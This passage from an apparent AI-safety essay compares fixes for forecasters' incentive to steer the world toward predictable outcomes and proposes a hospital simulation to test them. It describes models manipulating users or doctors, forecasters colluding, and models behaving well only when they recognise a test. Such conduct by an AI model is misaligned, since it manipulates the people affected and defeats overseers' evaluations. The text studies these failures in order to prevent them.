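Path-specific objectives, which Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed in 2022, require less of designers. Designers list the parts of the world that the system should have no reason to influence, such as people's political views. The system gets credit only for effects that don't pass through those parts.

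Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender got more clicks by making users more partisan. A path-specific score would calculate the clicks as if each user's views had stayed the same. On that score, showing a left-wing user eight right-wing articles would get 9.6 clicks, fewer than the 12 from showing left-wing articles throughout.

For a single forecast, this is close to a counterfactual oracle, except that it uses a causal model instead of real erasures. Designers still have to decide what belongs on the list and what would have happened without the system. The method removes only the reward for changing people, so the system may still change them by accident. Carroll and colleagues' recommender narrowed people's tastes even though it didn't plan ahead.

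### Which repairs remove the incentive

The table compares the repairs on the assumption that the system really does pursue the objective its designers gave it.

| Repair | Does a more predictable world still pay? | Are forecasts honest? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential scoring rule | Yes, at one extreme chosen by the designer | Nearly, for yes-or-no questions | Enormous differences in stakes |
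| Counterfactual oracle | Not through its answers | Yes, about a world where nobody reads them | Lost answers and repeated questions |
| Zero-sum scoring | No, if forecasters are equally informed | Yes, for the action taken | Unequal knowledge and collusion |
| Disinterested predictor | No, if training never rewards effects | Yes, if training reaches its target | Nobody can measure C or R |
| Added value terms | Yes, but other rewards may outweigh it | Not necessarily | Designers must specify values |
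| Path-specific objective | Not through the listed routes | About a world without those effects | Choosing the list and accidental effects |

Counterfactual oracles and zero-sum scoring look the most useful for now, because they remove the incentive without requiring anyone to describe a good world. Counterfactual oracles suit warnings about events that people can prevent, and zero-sum scoring suits choices between well-described actions. The disinterested predictor is meant to answer questions of every kind, but its safety depends on quantities that nobody has estimated.

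All these repairs change what training rewards, but Hudson's point about generalisation still applies, so a model may learn something else. Only experiments on capable models can show what a repair produces.

### A test on a capable model

Researchers could simulate a hospital in which AI models play the doctors and a capable language model forecasts the results of two treatments. They would decide at random whether the better or the worse treatment had the more predictable results. They would train one copy of the forecaster on an ordinary accuracy score for live results and check that it learned to steer doctors towards the more predictable treatment. Without this check, good behaviour in copies trained on a repaired objective might only mean that steering was too hard to learn.

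Other copies would each get the same training with one repair. Researchers would then move them to unfamiliar settings, such as a bank or a town council, where steering would again raise an ordinary prediction score. If a repaired model never steered in 3,000 independent trials, the researchers could be 95% confident that it would steer less than 0.1% of the time in similar conditions.

Researchers would also have to try to break each fix in the trials. They could test zero-sum scoring by giving one forecaster better information, or by giving both a shared aim and letting them exchange messages. They could test a counterfactual oracle by consulting a second oracle after each erasure, and a disinterested predictor by searching many separately trained copies for ones that underestimate the harm in orderly outcomes.

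A model might also behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that current models can sometimes do this and change their behaviour. Researchers should therefore make some trials indistinguishable from ordinary use and compare the results with those of more obvious tests. They should also repeat the experiment with increasingly capable models. If steering became more common as the models improved, a good result for one model would give little reason to trust a more capable one.
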